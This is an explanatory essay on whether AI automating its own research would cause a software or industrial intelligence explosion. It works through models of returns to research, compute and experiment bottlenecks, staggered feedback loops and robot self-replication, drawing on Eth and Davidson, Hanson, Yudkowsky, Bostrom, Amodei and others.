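Eth and Davidson (2025) give a detailed version of this argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They suppose that the amount of computer hardware stays fixed from the day AI can automate all of its own research. Better AI then has to come from better software, which includes training methods, data, network design and the programs that people build around a model. If progress still speeds up, they call the result a software intelligence explosion. The assumption removes slow chip production from the argument. They don't expect hardware to stay fixed in practice, and they note that more of it would make an explosion more likely.

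### A million researchers of human quality

In 1998, More granted the first premise but thought it proved little. People already have human-level intelligence, he pointed out, and cognitive scientists have not used it to make people more intelligent. He saw no reason for AI to do better. One AI might think much faster than one person, but a community of people can keep up by dividing the work. Fast thinkers would also need to run experiments and wait for the results.

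One reply is that people have failed to raise their own intelligence because brains are harder to change than software. In the 1998 email discussion, John Clark argued that an AI could pass every improvement straight to its successors, as happens with culture but not with genes. Hanson answered that this might make progress faster, other things being equal, but that Clark had not shown how much faster. A reader commenting on Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper argued that large-scale embryo selection for intelligence could probably produce a generation that included many people more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. If so, people have an option they have not used, and More's observation is weak evidence about what is possible.

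The other reply is that, although More was right that a community can match a fast individual, the machines would have the larger community. Training a leading AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the hardware used to train such a model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and they expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. They estimated that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worked on AI software, and that only a small minority of them were trying to improve the most advanced systems.

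How much larger the AI workforce would be depends on how much computation human-level thought takes. The first AI to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of computation to do what an expert does in one second. Eth and Davidson calculate that ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. They think the efficiency of AI software has been doubling about every six months. At that pace, it would take five years to cut the computation needed for the same thought by a factor of a thousand, so some years could pass between the first human-level AI and a vast workforce of them. The delay would be shorter if the first few thousand artificial experts sped up the research.

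Eth and Davidson chose the six-month doubling time as a compromise between two rates. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of given quality halved about every 3.6 months, but part of that fall came from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson then guessed that full automation would cut the doubling time to a month or two.

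More also granted that millions of fast human-level minds working together would make "impressively swift improvements", though he did not expect a radical break. So he and his opponents disagree mainly about how much AI improves when the amount of research rises a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the easy improvements

Hanson's 1998 comment on Vinge addressed the third and fourth premises. Hanson thought that improving intelligence would get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Many people seemed to picture an engineer that works on making itself 1 per cent more intelligent. If that task stayed equally hard as the engineer improved, each step would take less time than the last, and the engineer's intelligence would reach infinity on a finite date. But students also learn how to learn, and the benefit of further schooling still eventually falls,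 because schools teach the most valuable ideas early. Computers had likewise been making engineers more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law.

Yudkowsky had published an illustration of the runaway that Hanson doubted. He supposed that computers double in speed every two years until computers as intelligent as people take over the research. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, like the generations in Chalmers's later example, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

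Hanson replied that the number of people designing computer hardware had grown for half a century without a matching fall in the doubling time. He doubted that anyone would expect twice as many researchers to halve it. Yudkowsky then said that he had meant the scenario only to illustrate positive feedback, and agreed that it was not plausible as it stood, since nothing guaranteed that the doublings would continue forever. He based his argument on improvements in the quality of thought, along with nanotechnology and quantum computing. He also thought that, with the computing power of one human brain and a project the size of the Manhattan Project, he could produce a transhuman intelligence within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

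In an email to the list, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) gave "no big wins in intelligence" as an example of a flaw that would probably be fatal to every version of the singularity, not just his own. Hanson had complained that Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to stand in for Vinge's. Hanson guessed that AI progress depends on many small insights, which take years of reading and experience to accumulate. Clark asked what would happen if machines found these insights astronomically faster, and Hanson said he would need to hear why they would.

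Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the subject in 2008 in a long exchange on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky argued that a machine able to rewrite its own thinking process would create a kind of feedback that no earlier invention had. Hanson answered that competence comes mostly from a large stock of specific knowledge and tools, which many teams build and borrow from one another, so a single project is unlikely to leave the rest of the world behind. His answer is partly about who would be ahead, and a whole industry could still go from human-level to superhuman AI quickly without any one project getting far ahead of the others.

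Both could accept that feedback exists. Damien Sullivan, another contributor in 1998, observed that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. Growth had so far been exponential, and he could not see why adding AI would make it explosive. Anyone answering him has to say how strong the feedback is compared with the rising difficulty of the work.

### Returns to research

Eth and Davidson begin with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling needs six papers, which takes the two researchers three months, and the one after that needs eighteen, which takes four researchers four and a half months. Although the workforce keeps growing, each doubling takes 50 per cent longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing.

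If each doubling instead needs only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the first still takes two months, but the second needs three papers and takes a month and a half. Each later doubling also takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The total time approaches eight months, so efficiency becomes infinite after eight months in this example. Improvements get harder to find in both cases. The outcome depends on whether the number of papers needed for a doubling grows by more or less than a factor of two each time, because the workforce doubles each time.

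The general version has two parameters. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and R the amount of research, so that

dA/dt = k × R^λ × A^(1−β).

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1 because they duplicate one another's work; at λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the software:

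growth rate = k × R^λ × A^(−β).

While people do the research, R and A are separate. If the number of researchers grows steadily, A settles into growing as R^(λ/β), so each doubling of research brings λ/β doublings of software. This ratio is the returns to research, r. Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, R is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers. The growth rate becomes

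growth rate = constant × A^(λ−β).

The software's proportional growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The equation is the same one used earlier for machine intelligence, with p = 1 + λ − β.

The table takes β = 0.5 and assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes three months.

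| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings | Fifty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7% shorter | 22 months | 43 months |
| 1 | The same | 30 months | 12.5 years |
| 0.8 | 7% longer | 42 months | 108 years |

Whether r is just above or just below 1 makes little difference over the first ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 1.2 or r = 0.8, the pace changes by about 7 per cent with each doubling, so it takes ten doublings to double or halve. The tenth doubling takes 1.6 months at r = 1.2 and 5.6 months at r = 0.8. The fiftieth takes three days at r = 1.2 and seven and a half years at r = 0.8.

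Much of the debate about an intelligence explosion concerns whether r is above or below 1, which determines whether growth accelerates until it hits a physical limit. But the interval between human-level and superhuman AI can depend more on how long the first doubling takes and how many doublings are needed. If the first doubling takes one month, ten doublings take between 7 and 14 months across this range of r. If the first takes six months, ten take between 45 and 84 months.

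The value of r alone also does not determine how fast the doubling time changes. Eth and Davidson's calculations assume λ = 1, meaning no duplicated work. Under that assumption, r = 0.8 requires a β of 1.25, and ten doublings take 74 months instead of 42. Even then, progress that eventually fizzles can be fast at first. In one of their examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a roughly thirtyfold improvement in a bit under a year. That is perhaps about as much as leading AI systems were gaining in a year from software, hardware and spending combined.

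### What the estimates of r are worth

Researchers can estimate r before machines take over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Most of the figures Eth and Davidson collected come from Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
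| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical conditions | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The image-recognition estimate, which ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, is the most relevant to modern AI. The estimate in the last row is the roughest. Eth and Davidson calculated it by dividing the median rate of improvement across many families of algorithms (28 per cent a year) by the growth rate of the number of American programmers and computer science graduates (7 per cent a year).

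These figures mostly describe how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Eth and Davidson adjusted them upwards because improvements to a finished model multiply the gains from better training, and because new abilities have mattered more in practice than more efficient versions of old ones. Each adjustment might be as large as a factor of two. With both adjustments, their best guess for r was about 1 to 4.

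Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate of r again, to between 0.5 and 2, because hardware had been growing quickly throughout the period of the data. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger experiments. Bigger computers also kept giving researchers unexplored algorithms to look for, ones that work only at the new scale, and this would stop if hardware were fixed. In the worked example, with β at 0.5 and a first doubling of three months, ten doublings take 10 months if r is 2 and just over six years if r is 0.5. Eth and Davidson call an explosion on fixed hardware "at least decently likely", which is about as strong a claim as a range on both sides of 1 can support.

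Thorstad thinks the rising difficulty of research is a good reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because research effort rose eighteenfold. He argues that artificial researchers would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problems themselves, not from whoever works on them.

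But his example of Moore's law counts against his argument. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while an eighteenfold rise in research effort is only about four doublings. That gives an r of roughly 5, in line with the 5 to 7 that Eth and Davidson report for computer hardware. Improvements in chips became much harder to find, but they still came fast enough that progress would have exploded if chips alone had supplied the research effort. In reality, better chips also need factories, which don't multiply when chips improve. Hardly anyone disputes that research has diminishing returns, so the important question is how steeply they diminish.

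The comments under Harris's summary contain much the same exchange. One critic pointed out that standard economic growth models predict hyperbolic growth once AI can do most work, even though they assume that ideas get harder to find. A defender of the paper replied that Thorstad never treated diminishing returns as decisive. They are one of his five reasons for starting out sceptical, and he then asks whether the arguments for an explosion are good enough to overcome that scepticism.

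### Bostrom's ratio and Chalmers's example

The argument that Thorstad examines most closely is Bostrom's, in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom writes the speed of progress as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much optimization power it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. If a machine's design effort grows in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that the task becomes easier as the machine improves, with recalcitrance inversely proportional to the machine's intelligence. If human designers alone would double that intelligence every 18 months, and the machine's own effort at first equals theirs, then in his example intelligence doubles in 7.5 months,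 has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Bostrom based the falling recalcitrance on the history of computing, in which capacity had doubled about every 18 months while effort, he supposed, stayed roughly constant. In the notation used above, this means β = 0, so earlier discoveries never make later ones harder and r is infinite. Thorstad objects that effort was not constant, as the eighteenfold rise shows, and that hardware capacity is not intelligence. Both objections are sound and remove Bostrom's reason for expecting hyperbolic growth within 18 months, but r could still be finite and above 1.

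Thorstad is equally critical of Chalmers's evidence that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines. Chalmers pointed to Alan Turing, who helped to design the computer even though his abilities differed fairly little from those of an average person, who could not have done so. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The example also doesn't separate intelligence from skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but did not design a computer. The statistical estimates of r are much better evidence because they cover many years of research, but they too come from the past, and r could fall later.

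r must fall eventually, because fixed hardware can support only so much capability, and at that limit r is zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason for the limit to lie just above the human level. Presumably, humans are just the first animals intelligent enough to do science, and more intelligent minds are possible. Eth and Davidson also expect the first AI that can automate research to use far more computation in training than a human brain uses growing up, which suggests that AI could learn much more efficiently than it does.

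Estimates of how far away the limit lies are close to guesswork. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) based its estimate on interviews with people about how, and by how much, software might improve on the brain's efficiency. In the comments, the author accepted that the simulations should have used a much wider range for the limit, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Extending the range downward would also make small ones more likely. If the limit is only five doublings above the first human-level AI, progress stops there whatever r was at the start.

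### From more research to minds that are better in kind

Even a thousandfold improvement in software might not produce strong superhumanity. Eth and Davidson count software as doubled when AI can do twice as much cognitive work on the same hardware. Ten doublings could therefore mean a thousand times as many researchers of the same quality, which Vinge would call weak superhumanity, though on a very large scale. The equation for A doesn't explain where fundamentally better ideas about intelligence would come from, which was More's question.

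Eth and Davidson argue that AI has so far become useful mainly by gaining new abilities, and that companies mostly use gains in training efficiency to build more capable models rather than cheaper ones. If so, the research that reduces the compute needed for thinking would also make better thinking possible. Past progress is only a partial answer, though, because nobody has measured how many doublings separate a human-level AI from a qualitatively better one. The ten doublings in the worked case are only an illustration.

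Thorstad's evidence suggests the number could be large. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil-reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but it would be odd to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If each doubling of software adds a fixed amount of intelligence, intelligence still accelerates as the doubling time shrinks, but ten doublings add ten equal steps rather than multiplying intelligence a thousandfold.

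How much this matters depends on the scale, though. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and each additional 400 points of advantage multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the opponent's by ten. A steady gain in rating points therefore makes that ratio grow exponentially. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so we can't say whether its growth is really linear or exponential. We would instead need to know how much an extra unit on any given scale helps with AI research.

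### Whether experiments hold everything up

A thousand times as many researchers may get little done if they are all waiting for the same computers. Thorstad illustrates the general point with an algorithm of many steps, in which one slow step can limit the overall speedup. If nine-tenths of the running time can be eliminated but the rest cannot be reduced, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster.

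Whether a scarce input holds up progress depends on how easily researchers can replace it with something else. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Inputs with a σ above 1 are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Inputs with a σ below 1 are complements, like cars and drivers. A standard formula for research output, with equal weights on labour L and computing power for experiments C, is

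R = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The table starts with one unit of each and multiplies the labour while the computing power stays the same.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even without new computers, a million artificial researchers would transform the field if σ is 2, but if σ is 0.5, a tenfold increase in labour brings nearly all the benefit that adding labour can ever provide.

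In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made what they describe as the first empirical estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour, for leading AI companies. Their two models gave opposite results. In the baseline model, computing power and labour are strong substitutes, so self-improvement could speed up without being held back by a shortage of computing power. The other model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments and puts σ at about zero, which means extra labour could not make up for such a shortage. They caution that the data are limited, particularly on wages and on how much computing power companies devote to research, and they hope to run randomised trials.

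The two models disagree about what counts as an experiment. Suppose a company has enough hardware for 100 experiments a month and its software efficiency, A, rises tenfold. If it learns just as much from experiments of the old size, it can now run 1,000 a month. If it has to test ideas at the scale of its newest models, and those have also grown tenfold, it can still run only 100.

A complete hardware bottleneck would affect the timing far more than whether r is 0.8 or 1.2. If research output could not grow at all on fixed hardware, and the first doubling still took three months, ten doublings in the worked case would take almost 19 years. It would take that long even if AI could do everything a human researcher can, and the interval is about the length More had in mind.

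Eth and Davidson doubt that the bottleneck is so severe. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, so researchers can learn a good deal about large models from small experiments. Artificial researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and focus on methods that need little computation, such as better prompts and better programs around a finished model. These expectations are reasonable, but most are untested at the scale needed to support the argument. Predicting how a known method will perform when scaled up is also easier than finding out which of two new methods will work better.

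Training time is a separate limit. If each new generation of AI needs a two-month training run, ten generations take at least 20 months, however many researchers there are. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. In their example, training becomes 30 times as efficient, and the company makes the run three times shorter and the model ten times larger in computing terms. If every generation cut training time to a third, all the runs together would take at most three months. They conclude that training would delay an explosion but probably not prevent one.

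*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists further candidates for the scarce input: human labour, the computing power to run the artificial researchers, the power for training, and good data. Researchers disagree about whether data belongs on the list, since some evidence suggests that most algorithmic progress makes existing data go further. A commenter under the Harris summary made a similar point about all of these inputs. A company short of data, for example, can look for algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to produce more. This works only while the inputs are substitutes, so the argument again depends on σ.

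Human labour is a bottleneck only while some of the work still needs people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. In this model, better technology lets the same computers supply more AI research and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. A 1 per cent improvement in technology reduces that share by μ per cent, where μ is a parameter of the model.

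In the extreme case, research needs every task in fixed proportions, and people start with 10 per cent of the work. Automating everything else lets them spend all their time on that tenth, so research can become at most ten times faster. If μ is zero, the limit stays at ten times however efficient the machines become. After ten doublings of technology, the limit is about 320 times if μ is 0.5 and about 10,000 times if μ is 1. Efficiency alone cannot produce a runaway while people still do a fixed part of the work, but AI that keeps taking over their remaining tasks can. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which would still limit research even if μ were 1.

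### AI doing AI research in 2026

The equations describe research done entirely by machines, and by late 2026 machines were doing a growing share of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

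The company has nevertheless found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The two findings are compatible. If AI had taken over 26 per cent of the work and people spent no time on it, the remaining 74 per cent would take as long as before, and the whole would go only about 35 per cent faster. AI would have to take over half of the work to double the pace. The calculation is crude, since AI also helps with the work that people lead, and a share of the work isn't necessarily the same share of the time. But it shows why automation can rise steeply well before progress speeds up sharply.

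An independent test was less favorable to AI agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but each paper's original authors rejected the results. Two cases are very little evidence, but they suggest that the agents were better at carrying out experiments than at producing research that specialists would accept, and the first premise of the argument requires both abilities.

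In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam argues that results on OpenAI's real research tasks were flat, although AI was improving quickly by other measures. If he is right, the ability that matters most for a runaway was not the one improving fastest. By contrast, a paper by more than 20 researchers, which Exame reported on in September 2026, says some tentative extrapolations point to AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. That would bring the first premise much closer to being true, but r, σ and the number of doublings still to go would remain uncertain.

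## Whether AI would speed up all technologies together or in turn

More objected that the singularity seems to need every technology to take off at the same pace, and past rates of improvement mostly support his objection. But those rates reflect research done by people. AI that could do research in any field would give every technology the same new source of improvement, which is the best modern argument for expecting them to speed up together.

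Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in his 1998 comment on Vinge's idea. He thought the two most important future technologies were superintelligence and nanotechnology that could assemble nearly anything from individual molecules, and that either would lead to the other fairly soon. A superintelligence should be able to develop the molecular machines quickly. The machines could build computers more powerful than a brain, which researchers could use to train neural networks or run copies of outstanding human brains at higher speed.

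Bostrom did not expect nanotechnology alone to cause a singularity, because people would still have to design all the complicated things it could build. Vinge agreed, and both men treated thinking as the scarce input. If they were right, abundant thinking would speed up every field, though fields where most of the time is spent waiting for experiments would gain much less.

### A century of progress in a decade

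MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) quantified the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They measure AI's research effort by the number of human researchers who would be needed to do the same work. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimated that AI's was growing about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of given ability was falling tenfold and the computing power available to run models was growing 2.5-fold. This growth hardly affects the world's total research effort while AI does only a tiny part of it, but once AI does as much as people do, the total grows at close to AI's rate.

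They calculate that making a century of technological progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of that decade. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Human research effort growing at 4 per cent a year would rise about 50-fold over the century to keep up with problems that get harder. Making the same progress in a decade also requires working ten times as fast, which brings the total to about 500-fold.

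In the conservative scenario, companies can no longer enlarge their training runs by the time AI matches human research effort, and AI does not cause runaway improvement in its own software. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. That would be enough to produce the progress that would take more than 300 years at the current pace.

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not expect all fields to speed up equally. Progress would speed up most in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and less in drug development and high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. In response to worries about slow fields, they argue that the slowest fields don't determine the average pace. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress at all, they argue, the other fields could supply a century's worth of progress, so their overall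 estimate does not require all fields to advance at the same pace.

They also expect AI to get more out of each experiment. When equipment is scarce, it would make sense to devote the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choosing the best experiments and analysing the results. To allow for the remaining delays, they raise the required growth in research effort to 10,000-fold, a thousandth of what their conservative scenario provides. That margin depends on their allowance for physical delays, which is only a guess. Where thinking cannot replace experiments, no amount of it is enough. With σ at 0.5 in the formula used earlier for AI research, ten million times as much thinking would only double a field's output.

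### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reached a similar figure for biology in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He assumed an AI more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then asked how much difference extra intelligence would make, given everything else that research needs. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. His list of limits has five entries:

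- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and hardware set their own pace, and many experiments have to build on earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can.
- **Human constraints.** These include laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
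- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation takes a minimum amount of energy.

Only the physical laws are absolute, and Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of the other limits over time. It might, for example, learn from cell cultures what now requires live animals.

He is optimistic about biology because he thinks a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of its progress. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them. The same few researchers often make several, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, AI could work on many at once.

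He therefore guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, a period he calls the "compressed 21st century". He is open to a thousand years of progress in that period but very sceptical of a hundred years in a single year. A thousand projects can run at the same time, but experiments that build on each other have to be done in order, and each takes time.

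Hindsight makes the CRISPR example look stronger than it is. Biologists in the 1980s could not know which of the many odd features of bacteria would be worth studying. Millions of AI biologists could investigate them all, but they would need enough laboratories.

Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so only a huge study can detect the benefit. Regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines in nine months because they worked very well. If AI designs much better drugs, trials might take about a year. That would remove much of the delay for treatments whose effects appear quickly, but not for drugs against ageing, because ageing takes decades.

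### The same increase in three fields

Fields can surge at different times even when AI increases research effort in all of them on the same day, because new ideas take longer to test in some fields than in others. Suppose AI multiplies research effort by ten in software, chip manufacture and drug development. Ten times as many ideas enter testing, and the same share of them succeed. Each idea has to pass one test before anyone can use it, which takes a week in software, a year in chip manufacture and eight years in drug development. Each field continues at its old pace for that long, then advances ten times as fast.

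The table shows total progress, counted in years at the old pace.

| Time since the increase | Software | Chip manufacture | Drug development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 years | 50 | 41 | 5 |
| 8 years | 80 | 71 | 8 |
| 10 years | 100 | 91 | 28 |
| 20 years | 200 | 191 | 128 |

For eight years, patients would see no sign of change in drug research. After that, all three fields would advance at the same pace, though drug development would stay about 72 years' worth of progress behind software. The pattern would look like three separate surges over the first eight years, but over the whole century it might look like one takeoff with a staggered start.

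The example assumes that ideas are independent. If each round of research has to learn from the last, ten years allow about 520 rounds in software, ten in chip manufacture and one in drug development. Extra effort can improve a round but can't add another, though shorter tests would. If, by year 3, AI finds a reliable way to test drugs in two years instead of eight, the first of the new drugs arrive in year 5. But someone has to show that the quicker test is reliable, and the obvious way is to compare its predictions with the results of long trials.

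### Three loops with different delays

AI research has its own slow and fast parts. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, divide it into three feedback loops, each of which could make AI better at improving AI:

- **Software.** AI designs better training methods, data and programs around finished models. The main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months.
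- **Chip technology.** AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and TSMC, which makes them. Factories need months to adopt a new process. At recent growth rates, they would then need about a year to print as many chips as already exist.
- **Chip production.** Robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them. A new factory takes years.

They expect AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then factory building. AI companies already have the data and short experiments that would help automate software research. Chip researchers often pass on specialised knowledge in person, and building factories requires advanced robots.

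Davidson and colleagues compare the loops using effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. They call the figures in the last two columns very rough.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months | 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Many months | 65% | 10⁶ times |
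| Chip production | Years | 80% | 10⁵ times |

The chances of each loop accelerating apply only if AI does all the work in the loop and regulation or conflict doesn't interfere. The software loop is the fastest but also the least likely to keep accelerating, because improvements may become too hard to find. The number of robots, however, can keep growing exponentially even if their design never changes, because twice as many robots can build twice as many more. Any improvement to the design makes that growth accelerate. Scarce materials could weaken this effect, though innovation has more than made up for shortages in the past.

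The limits are even less certain than the chances. For software, Davidson and colleagues suppose that the first AI to match top human experts takes 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses in learning. They guess that software could become another ten million times more efficient than the brain. They base the limit for chip technology on the minimum energy that ordinary computation requires, and the limit for chip production on the sunlight that reaches Earth. Capturing all of the Sun's output would raise the production limit another billionfold.

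### How a stalled loop can start again

Feedback loops with different delays and limits can produce a series of surges from a single cause. Davidson and colleagues consider three scenarios fairly plausible. In the gradual one, software and chip research are too weak to accelerate progress, and AI improves at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 until automated factories slowly build up speed. In the bumpy one, a rapid software explosion slows after a roughly thousandfold improvement, and chips later restart rapid growth. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold over months, and AI uses its new abilities to shorten the delays in chip research and factory building before software slows.

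A numerical version of the bumpy scenario shows what the pause might look like. Software efficiency doubles every three months and the stock of chips every twelve, so effective compute doubles five times a year. After two and a half years, software efficiency has doubled ten times and can't improve further. At the start of year 6, robots begin to build chip factories, and the stock of chips starts to double every three months.

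| Period | Source of growth | Doublings a year | Total doublings by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to year 2.5 | Software and chips | 5 | 12.5 |
| Year 2.5 to year 6 | Chips only | 1 | 16 |
| Year 6 to year 7 | Chips from robot-built factories | 4 | 20 |

Twenty doublings make a millionfold increase, which MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate is about the difference in training between GPT-2, whose answers were barely coherent, and GPT-4. This increase takes seven years here, but would take four without the software limit and ten without the robots. In reality, a larger supply of chips would probably make new software improvements possible, so the software loop could restart too.

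The rapid scenario comes closest to a single takeoff, because the next loop speeds up before anyone notices the last one slowing. Davidson and colleagues argue that slow steps need not slow down the rest, because AI would use its early gains to shorten the longer delays, and because the slowest kinds of work, such as basic materials science, contribute only a small part of progress. But they consider a takeoff of minutes, hours or days very unlikely, since training a model takes months and computing power is limited.

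### Robots that build robots

The chip-production loop needs a much larger change in industry, which *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes in three stages. Davidson and Hadshar call the study a rough research note and are less confident in it than in their other work.

AI first directs human workers, for example by watching through a camera they wear and giving advice in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better individual work could double output, better-run firms could triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. They multiply these estimates and round the result to a one-off tenfold gain. But the gains probably overlap, since the best firms are productive partly because they employ the best workers.

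In the next stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. The estimate for the first doubling is about a year, although another passage in the note gives "a few years". It comes from two calculations:

1. American manufacturers produce value each year worth about half of their buildings and machines. If all of it went into making more buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
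2. A humanoid robot that works day and night at twice the average worker's productivity does about $240,000 of work a year. It costs about $100,000 to make, so it pays for itself in five months. The need to build new factories lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years, and cheap AI design work might shorten it to one year or less.

As production grows, robots become cheaper to make, so the next ones are built faster. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from past experience with other products that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in number, and the first doubling takes a year, then the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. The total time approaches six years as the doublings continue.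 It would approach two years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling in number, and ten years if it doubled after every five.

Growth would have to slow before then, as robots ran short of matter or energy. The final stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build other machines. Davidson and Hadshar guess at the top speed of growth from animals such as fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which take about six weeks. In this account, nanotechnology, which Bostrom expected soon after superintelligence, comes after a long build-up of robots, unless AI can develop it sooner.

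*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) also concludes from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. This adds only limited support, since one of Davidson and Hadshar's calculations uses the same kind of data. Both figures apply to the economy after full automation and don't cover how long it would take to get there.

Robot production would start from the slower pace of existing factories. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, it doubles about every three years on average. The supply of precision gears limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. Output could therefore double almost five times before manufacturers need more gears, and Epoch expects them to increase the supply. New factories take time to build, so a sudden jump in output is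 unlikely at first.

Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses why the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. Their view fits the odds in the table of loops. But physical industry could be more likely to accelerate than software and still start much later.

### When the slowest task sets the pace

A series of surges in technology might add little to the economy if some necessary work stayed slow. Jones (2026) points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can do a calculation almost instantly, but people still have to decide which calculations are worth doing. Jones uses the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back the rest.

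Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build these links into a model in which tasks are complements, with σ well below 1. If σ is 0.5, total output is

output = 1/(s₁/x₁ + s₂/x₂ + … + sₙ/xₙ),

where x₁ is the amount of task 1 that the economy performs, s₁ is that task's initial share of total costs, and the shares add up to 1. Every x starts at 1, so output starts at 1 too.

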